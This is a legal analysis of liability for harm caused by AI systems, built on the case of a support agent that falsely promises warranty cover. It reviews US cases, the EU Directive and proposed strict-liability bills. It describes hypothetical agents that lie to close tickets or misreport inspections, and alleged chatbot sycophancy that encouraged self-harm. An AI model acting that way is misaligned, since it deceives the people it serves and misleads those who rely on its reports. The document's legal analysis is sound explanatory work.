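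The scalded customer could use this rule against the retailer, because it sold the washing machine, but not against the developer. However, the agent spoke only to her, and the American Law Institute expressed no opinion on whether the rule covers a statement to an individual. Her argument is stronger if the agent routinely says yes, because a false answer given to everyone who asks is much like a false label, while a random error in one chat is not. Neither argument helps with the $900, because it isn't physical harm. A warranty's coverage is also arguably not part of a machine's character or quality.

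### Is the agent's answer a product?

American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill from eating wild ones that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product, so its publisher wasn't strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

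A support agent is like the encyclopedia because it delivers words, and like the chart because people use it for practical tasks. The most influential decision on how to classify a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which arose from the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to kill himself, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants included Google and Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app.

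In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that ideas and expressions aren't products, but held that the app was a product for claims about its design. Besides objecting to what the characters said, Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used characters programmed with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations could happen only because of these alleged design defects.

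This distinction helps the scalded customer if she bases her claim on the agent's design rather than on the wrong answer it gave her. She could argue that its makers rewarded it for closing tickets and built in no check against the manual. But every answer an AI system gives results from its design in some way. If any design choice behind a false answer is enough to support a claim, the rule that information isn't a product hardly restricts claims against AI companies. Courts will have to decide how closely the design choice must relate to the harm.

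Garcia's complaint also included a deception claim, which alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. The judge let this claim proceed under Florida's consumer protection statute because the complaint alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. She noted that it never specifically alleged that he thought the therapists were licensed. A claim under that statute therefore requires that the misleading design misled the person who was harmed.

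Her ruling on Google matters for any developer that supplies a model to another company. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed models and computing infrastructure tailored to Character Technologies' needs, and the judge found this sufficient at that stage. A developer that helped the retailer connect its model to the warranty database and set the reward would be in a similar position. A developer that only licensed a standard model would have a better defence.

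### Speech protection and Section 230

The First Amendment protects people who want to receive speech as well as those who speak. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. If that argument had succeeded, it would have defeated all of Garcia's claims. The judge let the company raise its users' rights, but found that it hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI system. At that stage of the case, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

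*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises this analysis as cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is fair, since the judge mostly postponed the question. But the retailer would gain little even if a higher court held that chatbots' output is speech, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, such as a shop's false answer about a machine it sold.

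Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a separate defence, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people who sue over a defamatory post usually have to sue its author. The defence fits a chatbot badly because the company's own system writes the answer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

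The Section 230 defence is more plausible when a chatbot repeats someone else's text. If the retailer's own warranty page contained the error and the agent quoted it, the developer could argue that the retailer had provided the information. In both versions of the running example, however, the documents are right and the agent contradicts them. Claimants have also had some success avoiding Section 230 by suing over design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again refused to let the law shield social media companies from claims that their platforms harmed young users.

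### Where the American cases stand

*Garcia* ended without a trial or an appeal. In July 2025, the judge refused to certify her ruling for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' lawsuits. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask for the case to be reopened. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of what a complaint must allege, and other courts are free to reject it. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects a long period of litigation over questions the settlements left open.

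The largest group of cases, now in San Francisco, consists of twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from across California. A Superior Court judge ordered in February 2026 that they be coordinated (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They blame its "sycophantic design", a tendency to please users that resembles the support agent's tendency to say yes. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", which would put it outside product liability. Courts have already disagreed over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California judge decided that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined each feature separately and treated some as products.

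National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises another difficulty, that nobody can trace a language model's output to a particular piece of programming. Claimants who can't say which part of the design failed may struggle to propose a better one. This seems surmountable, because an alternative design can be a different training reward or a check on the output, and a claimant can test whether it reduces the harm without knowing what happens inside the model. The handover to a human in the scalding example is one such design.

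Other cases are at an early stage:

- A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
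- A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he sued in a California state court.

The pastor's case is the closest to the scalding example, because the alleged injury came from believing a false answer. It is also a harder test of the rule in *Winter* than the suicide cases, because the pastor's main complaint is that the advice was wrong, while the claimants in those cases can point to human mannerisms and missing age checks.

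### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation treats software as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the Directive's introductory recitals, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

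Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. This is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test, and the claimant needn't show that the manufacturer was at fault. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under their control, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. A developer that updates its model remotely keeps that control for as long as customers use the model. The Directive also gives claimants new rights to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

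The closed list of losses is what defeats the warranty customer. A summary by the European Parliament sets out the only three kinds of damage that qualify:

1. death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
2. damage to property, or its destruction;
3. destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

Her $900 is a pure economic loss, which the Directive does not cover even if the agent is defective, so she would have to rely on consumer or contract law instead.

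The scald is a personal injury, so it falls within the list. The customer could claim her $12,000 of treatment costs, and national law would determine whether she could also claim for pain. If she had paid $900 for an unnecessary repair during the same chat, she would bear that loss herself.

Her remaining obstacle is a recital under which information isn't a product, so the Directive doesn't cover the content of media files or e-books. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A developer would compare its agent's answer to that advice. The better view is that the two differ, because a newspaper only carries text that a person wrote,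 whereas the agent is software that produced the wrong answer itself. No court has yet decided this question under the new Directive.

She would normally sue the developer. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable without fault for injuries to people, though not for lost money. The retailer puts its name on its support agent but doesn't sell it. A court might still treat the retailer as the manufacturer, especially if it had retrained the model on its own support tickets.

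A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. AI behaviour often surprises its makers, but their surprise isn't enough for this development-risk defence, which depends on what anyone could have discovered. The defence is unlikely to cover the support agent's tendency to say yes, which a few hundred trial questions would reveal. It is more promising for a new kind of misbehaviour that no existing test detects. Member states are allowed to drop the defence, and Finland's draft law does so, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and at least six others intend to keep it.

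EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were far behind in August. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A directive doesn't apply directly between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured customer must mostly rely on the older national law, which doesn't clearly cover software.

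In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as arguing, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a poor guide to what is missing, because the Directive already covers an exploding charger and software that injures someone. It does not cover people who have only lost money.

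### The AI LEAD Act

An American bill would include them. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S.2937) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The bill classifies AI systems as products and lets people sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the $900 qualifies. A claimant can sue a developer on four grounds, each of which requires proof that the fault or defect caused the harm.

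| Ground | What the claimant must prove | How it applies to the $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | Lack of reasonable care and, usually, a reasonable alternative design | Promising if the developer chose to reward closed tickets |
| Negligent failure to warn | Lack of reasonable care in warning of a risk the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Possible if a warning would have led her to check the warranty |
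| Express warranty | The AI system failed to match a factual claim or promise the developer made about it | Weak, unless the developer had promised accurate answers |
| Strict liability | A "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use | Doubtful, because courts usually associate danger with physical harm |

The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system, so a developer couldn't argue that an unplanned habit of saying yes wasn't part of the design. But the first two grounds still require carelessness, so only the fourth might help the victim of a carefully tested agent. The requirement of an alternative design applies expressly to the first ground and not to the fourth, and the bill doesn't define a defective condition. The strict claim would cover cases that negligence doesn't if courts defined the term by consumer expectations,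 but it would add little if they used risk-utility. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for defendants in product cases, also asks what would count as a defect in software, and notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

The bill would shift liability from deployers to developers. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If the developer can pay and is already a defendant, the court would have to dismiss an otherwise blameless deployer on request. In the warranty case, the result would be the opposite of *Moffatt*, where the deployer paid. The customer could probably still sue the retailer under state consumer law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

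The bill is less clear about a retailer that trained the agent to close tickets. A change that the developer authorised isn't a "substantial modification", so the retailer might escape liability for a reward it chose. But the bill also counts fine-tuning as part of design, and anyone who designs an AI system is a developer, which would include the retailer. The second reading is more sensible, because it places liability on the company that could have chosen a better reward.

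Contract terms couldn't waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability. According to the sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), the law would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the lawsuit began afterwards, so developers could owe money for answers their systems have already given.

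The bill has had no recorded action since it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass in its current form, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a separate draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

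## What would strict liability for AI deception look like?

The AI LEAD Act would still require most claimants to prove carelessness or a defect. Other proposals would drop both requirements and make developers pay however careful they had been. These proposals need another way to decide which harms developers pay for. Bills in Rhode Island and New York compare the AI system with a human who did the same thing. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, liability depends on the size of the disaster, and under European proposals it depends mainly on how risky the system's job is.

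### Judging the system as if it were human

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil supported the first bills meant to close this gap, which Representative Lauren Carson and Senator Victoria Gu introduced in Rhode Island in early 2025. Their statement, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), explains that victims have little recourse when a system does something harmful that its user never intended, because the user did nothing wrong and the developer's negligence is hard to prove.

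Carson's bill is H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). A developer would be strictly liable under it if:

1. its model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it;
2. the user didn't intend that conduct and couldn't reasonably have anticipated it, and the same is true of any intermediary that fine-tuned the model or built software around it;
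3. the injured person wasn't a user of the model;
4. the injury would count as actual harm in an ordinary negligence claim.

The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with most copies of them. It excludes defamation, probably because the Supreme Court has restricted defamation liability without fault. Gu's bill, S 358, uses the same definition of covered models and the same presumption about mental states, according to LegiPlex's *Rhode Island Senate Bill S0358* (2025).

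The third condition probably excludes the warranty customer. H 5224 doesn't define "user", but a court would most likely call her one because she typed the question and read the answer. The condition makes sense for a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, but not much for deception, because the person deceived by an AI system's answer is usually the user who asked for it.

Some victims of deception aren't users. Suppose the agent also emails a repair shop that the warranty covers the job, and the shop does $900 of work that nobody pays for. The shop could claim if its loss counts as actual harm, which is doubtful because ordinary negligence claims usually require an injury or damage to property. The second condition may also block the claim, because a retailer that had read the developer's published rate of false promises could reasonably have anticipated this one. The developer then wouldn't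 be strictly liable, and the shop would have to sue the retailer under existing law.

Carson's second attempt, H 8052, is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It has no size threshold, protects users as well as bystanders, and covers "all injuries" without mentioning the actual harm element of negligence. The warranty customer could therefore use it, and her $900 loss is more likely to count as an injury. But the claim against the developer now fails if the agent's conduct resulted from negligence by the user or an intermediary. If the agent answered falsely because the retailer carelessly gave it an outdated list of warranties, the customer would again have to sue the retailer for negligence.

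H 8052 also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so a retailer that carefully fine-tuned its agent would be strictly liable for the agent's false answers. A retailer that was careless in fine-tuning could argue that it was a negligent intermediary and that the bill didn't apply. The wording allows this argument, though a court would probably reject it because it rewards carelessness.

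### Presuming a state of mind

If the customer's only loss is $900, she may have to show that a human would have committed deceit, since many American courts give consumers no remedy for a merely careless statement that costs them money. Deceit requires scienter, so the court needs some way to decide what a machine knew. Both of Carson's bills contain the same procedure:

1. The customer proves what the agent did and in what circumstances.
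2. The judge or jury decides whether a person who acted similarly in similar circumstances would, more likely than not, have had the required state of mind.
3. If so, the law presumes that the agent had it too.
4. The developer may offer contrary evidence, but the presumption stands unless that evidence persuades the judge or jury.

If the evidence about the agent's knowledge is evenly balanced, the customer wins on that point. The developer also can't argue in its defense that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

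The presumption works best when the agent's own log contradicts what it said. For example, the log might show that the agent looked up the warranty, treated the repair as excluded and then told the customer it was covered. A human clerk who did that would almost certainly have known the answer was false, so the developer would have to prove that its agent did not know.

When training has rewarded a habit, the result depends on how much of the agent's situation the court assumes the imaginary clerk shares. A clerk who earns a bonus for every closed ticket and says "I've checked your warranty" without looking at it is at least reckless. A clerk who gets no bonus and answers from memory may honestly believe that the repair is covered. It is unclear whether the "similar circumstances" in the bills include a training reward.

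A random error can also trigger the presumption, because it may leave the same log as a lie. If the agent retrieved the right clause and contradicted it by chance, the imaginary clerk who read the clause and said the opposite would still look like a liar. The developer could respond by replaying the conversation 1,000 times. If the agent answers correctly in 990 replays, and its errors about other repairs go against customers about as often as in their favour, the false answer was probably random. If it wrongly says yes in 900 replays, but answers correctly when closing the ticket no longer earns it a reward, the developer will struggle to rebut the presumption.

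KnownLieBench similarly compares a model's answers with and without an incentive. Such tests are a sensible way to tell a lie from an accident, but using them in a strict liability case would have the parties arguing about what the model knew and what its answer was meant to achieve.

### The standard-of-care and capabilities-failure defences

Under H 5224, a developer escapes strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The more natural reading is that the model must have met this standard in the conversation at issue. Negligence law judges what someone did on the occasion in question, and a good record doesn't excuse a clerk who lies to one customer. Suppose human clerks wrongly promise cover in 5% of conversations and the agent does so in 4%. The developer might argue that the agent's better record is a defence to every claim,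 including one about a contradicted statement, but on the more natural reading that record wouldn't be enough.

The other defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user intended or reasonably expected, but a human who behaved the same way wouldn't have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. If the warranty is so badly worded that a careful clerk would misread it, the agent's misreading is a capabilities failure.

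Whether other honest errors qualify depends on the kind of loss. If the agent tells a customer that she can safely open a hot washing machine and she is burned, the defence fails even if the error was honest, because a human who carelessly said the same would be liable. A careless but honest clerk might not be liable for the $900, because that loss is purely financial. In that case, the agent's honest error is a capabilities failure even if it was careless. A false answer given to close the ticket isn't, as long as the court accepts that the agent knew it was false. The developer would therefore argue that its agent was confused, and the customer would argue that it lied. The drafters meant to spare victims an inquiry into the developer's fault, but victims with financial losses would face an inquiry into the agent's intent instead.

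In H 5224, the capabilities-failure defence has little effect. The claimant must already show that a human would have committed a wrong, so a claim that fits the defence would fail anyway. H 8052 changes this by making both defences "absolute" and extending them to liability "under the common law or existing statutes". A developer could then use them against claims that don't depend on how a human would have behaved, such as a product liability claim for a burn. A retailer that fine-tuned its agent would count as a developer, so it might even defeat a claim under a consumer statute that requires no intent. The bill is meant to help victims, but it could leave some of them worse off than they are now. The scope of the defences is also unclear, because they apply to "covered models", a term that H 8052 no longer defines.

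### New York and Washington

New York's A 8833, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act*, is nearly a copy of H 5224. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in June 2025 with the same training threshold, presumption and defences, and it also protects only non-users. The main difference is that only a company that performed a covered model's initial training would pay. The bill doesn't mention fine-tuned copies, so a developer could argue that an agent retrained by a retailer is no longer the developer's model.

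None of these bills has left committee. Rhode Island committees recommended holding all three of that state's bills for further study: H 5224 in February 2025 and S 358 that March, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025), and H 8052 in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). New York's bill went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the two-year session ends this winter.

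Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But few precedents establish whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. "Third parties" would also find it easier to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If that phrase excludes a system's own users, the draft won't help most people deceived by AI systems.

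A competing draft in the Senate could make the state bills pointless. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care sounds more like negligence than strict liability. Whether the draft would also override a state liability statute depends on wording that the negotiators could still change.

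### Liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute published a bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. Unlike the Rhode Island bills, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, doesn't compare the model with a human. It declares the development of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", the category that courts already apply to blasting with explosives. A developer that trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations would be strictly liable if the model caused:

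- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within a year.

The deaths and injuries can occur in a single event or add up over twelve months. Fault and intent are irrelevant, and the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, behaved unexpectedly or seemed to have intentions of its own. Deployers are exempt from the Act but remain liable under other law, and a developer can't pass the cost on to them by contract.

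Suppose an AI agent that schedules maintenance for a power grid falsely reports that it has inspected some safety switches, and a blackout follows. The developer would be liable under the ARCH Act whether the false report was a random error, came from a habit that training had rewarded, or contradicted the agent's own records. Unlike the Rhode Island and New York bills, the Act avoids the question of intent.

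But the ARCH Act doesn't cover ordinary losses. More than 1.1 million customers would have to lose $900 each before their losses passed $1 billion, and even then a wasted repair bill isn't damage to property. The customer would have to rely on claims the Act leaves in place, such as fraud and negligence. The Act also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, although its findings state that individual victims and deployers can't absorb or insure against harm on this scale. If a liable developer can't pay, its victims won't be compensated.

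A companion text, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), has no such gap in principle. It would classify frontier models as products and allow joint liability across the companies that develop and supply them. But it lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, so claimants would still have to prove a defect. According to the headline of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, a New Jersey bill would also treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable.

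### The European proposals

European institutions have considered strict liability for longer, but haven't adopted it for AI. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning the people or companies that control a system's risks and benefit from running it, should pay for the harm those systems cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025) explains that an operator's only defence would have been force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Operators would have had to carry insurance. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss.

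The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, chose a weaker approach. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept national fault rules and made fault-based claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have presumed a causal link and ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the warranty customer could show that the retailer had breached a duty to monitor its agent, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the false answer. The presumption wouldn't have helped the victim of a random error by a carefully monitored agent, since nobody was at fault. Disclosure orders wouldn't have helped her either, because the EU's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring, not shop support desks.

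The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025).

Bertolini had criticised the directive for giving victims little in return for its complexity, and thought that keeping it unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each one. It explains why with the example of a man with a bionic arm who dies when his car leaves the road. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerves, or a technician may have serviced it poorly, and his family can't tell which. Under Bertolini's rule, they would claim from one operator, which could then recover money from whoever was really responsible. The warranty customer has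 a milder version of the same problem, because she doesn't know whether the developer's training or the retailer's instructions produced the false answer.

But the study's own proposal wouldn't cover her, because the agent isn't high-risk. The 2020 text had a second rule for all other AI systems, which presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had chosen, monitored and maintained the system carefully. Under that rule, a retailer that had never checked the agent's answers would have been liable, but not one whose agent made a random error despite good checks. Bertolini would drop the second rule. The legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush, so the rule would gradually replace most of ordinary tort law.

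### The designs compared

| | H 5224, S 358 and A 8833 | H 8052 | ARCH Act | AI Liability Directive | Parliament's 2020 proposal (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers of very large models | Any developer, including one that only fine-tunes | Frontier developers, jointly | Whoever is at fault | Operators; Bertolini prefers a single operator |
| Who can claim | Non-users | Anyone injured | Victims of a catastrophe; the state can seek penalties | Anyone with a fault claim under national law | Anyone harmed |
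| Which losses count | Actual harm, as in negligence | "All injuries", except in defamation claims | Mass death or injury, infrastructure disruption, over $1 billion of property damage | Those that national law recognises | Death, injury, property damage, some economic loss |
| Trigger | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human | The same | A frontier model causes catastrophic harm | Fault, with help in proving causation | A high-risk system causes harm |
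| Main defences | Human standard of care; capabilities failure; a user or intermediary could have anticipated the conduct | The first two, now absolute; negligence by a user or intermediary | None based on care, autonomy or apparent intent | No fault, or no causal link | Force majeure |
| Insurance required | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the developer or retailer owe the $900? | Probably not, as she is a user | Possibly, if a human would have committed deceit | No | Only if someone was at fault | No, as the agent isn't high-risk |
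| Status in December 2026 | In committee or held for study | Held for study | Model text | Withdrawn | Never became law |

### A rule triggered by a false and material statement

None of these designs is specific to deception. The most direct alternative would make a company pay whenever its AI system makes a false and material statement to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Liability would not depend on what the system or its makers knew. Each term in this rule would still need a definition, and some are hard to define.

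To decide whether a statement was false, a court needs something to compare it with. For the warranty answer, that is the warranty as it stood when the agent replied. A general-purpose chatbot can make claims about anything, and for many of them no such document exists. The rule would therefore work best if limited to facts that the deployer controls or claims to know, such as its prices, its policies and its staff's qualifications. Materiality is easier to judge, because courts could borrow the FTC's definition. The rule would also have to exclude opinions, predictions and fiction.

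The legislature would have to decide who is responsible for the statement. The deployer is the natural choice because it presents the answer to the public and can check it against its own documents. It could recover from the developer if the model didn't perform as promised. The legislature would also have to define the loss. The American measure for innocent misrepresentation might give the customer nothing, so the rule should instead put her in the position she would have been in without the false answer. She would then receive $900 if she would otherwise have declined the repair.

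Such a rule would cover many statements that aren't deceptive. Suppose an agent answers 100,000 questions a year about whether a warranty covers a repair, the warranty does cover it in 80% of cases, and the agent gets 1% of its answers wrong at random. It wrongly tells 800 customers that they aren't covered and 200 that they are. None of these errors serves a goal, but the retailer would owe money to every customer who reasonably relied on a wrong answer and lost money as a result.

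The rule could also apply to errors that didn't start with the AI system. A manufacturer may have sent the retailer the wrong warranty, in which case a printed leaflet would have misled the customer too. Or the customer may have typed the wrong model number and received an answer that is true of a different machine. A court could reject her claim because the agent answered the question she asked, but it would have to decide how much an agent should do to confirm what a customer means.

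A strict liability rule that covered only false statements would miss some deception. An AI agent might truthfully tell a customer that "most repairs of this kind are covered" but leave out that hers is an exception, and she may order the repair believing it is covered. The rule would have to cover misleading omissions too, and a court would then have to decide what the agent should have disclosed.

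A narrower rule could target functional deception based on the direction of the agent's errors. If the agent says yes to 20% of customers whose repairs are excluded, and no to only 1% of those whose repairs are covered, its errors lean heavily towards the answer that closes tickets. A court could establish this without deciding what the agent believed. But the customer would need the retailer's records to prove it, so the rule would have to include a right to see them, like the one in the withdrawn directive but not limited to high-risk systems. The rule would also exclude the 200 customers who were wrongly told by an unbiased agent that they were covered, and any of them who ordered a $900 repair would have to pay for it.

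## Would strict liability reduce the harm?

Strict liability would compensate customers who must bear their own losses under a negligence rule. It might not make AI agents mislead fewer people, because that depends on what companies would do differently if they had to pay for every loss, not just those they caused carelessly.

### Two filters

Suppose the retailer's agent misleads 100 customers a year and each loses $900, for a total of $90,000. For $40,000 a year, the retailer could add a filter that checks each answer against the warranty before the customer sees it. The filter would prevent 60 of the losses, saving customers $54,000. A second filter would also cost $40,000 a year but would prevent only ten more losses, worth $9,000.

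Omitting the first filter is negligent because the filter costs less than the harm it prevents, but omitting the second is not. If every misled customer files a claim and courts make no mistakes, the yearly costs are as follows.

| Retailer's choice | Cost of filters | Customers' losses | Total cost | Retailer pays under negligence | Retailer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
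| No filter | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $54,000 | $90,000 |
| First filter | $40,000 | $36,000 | $76,000 | $40,000 | $76,000 |
| Both filters | $80,000 | $27,000 | $107,000 | $80,000 | $107,000 |

Under either rule, the retailer's cheapest choice is to add the first filter and skip the second. Strict liability therefore doesn't make this retailer any more careful. It only moves the remaining $36,000 from the customers to the retailer.

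But a company that pays for the remaining harm also has to consider that harm when deciding how widely to use the agent (what economists call the activity level). Suppose $30,000 of the remaining $36,000 in losses comes from questions about extended warranties, and that using the agent for these questions saves the retailer $20,000 in staff time. Under negligence, the retailer keeps the $20,000 and its customers lose $30,000. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to pay the $30,000, so it would give these questions back to its staff. If the staff answered them correctly, customers' losses would fall to $6,000.

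### What courts can judge

The table assumes that courts know about the first filter. If no outsider knows that it exists or how well it works, customers can't prove that the retailer was careless to omit it. The retailer then saves $40,000 by omitting it, and its customers lose an extra $54,000. Under strict liability, the retailer would add the filter to save money, and no court would have to assess it.

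Gabriel Weil, who helped design Rhode Island's Senate bill, makes a similar argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He says courts take a narrow view of care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects them to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Strict liability gives developers, who are best placed to find better precautions, a reason to look for them.

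Weil was replying to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), which argues that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to set rules for AI. That is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because a court applying strict liability still has to decide what caused the loss, but not how a careful developer would have trained its model.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can also find the decision to release a model negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English cricket case, Lord Reid said that if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case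 in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

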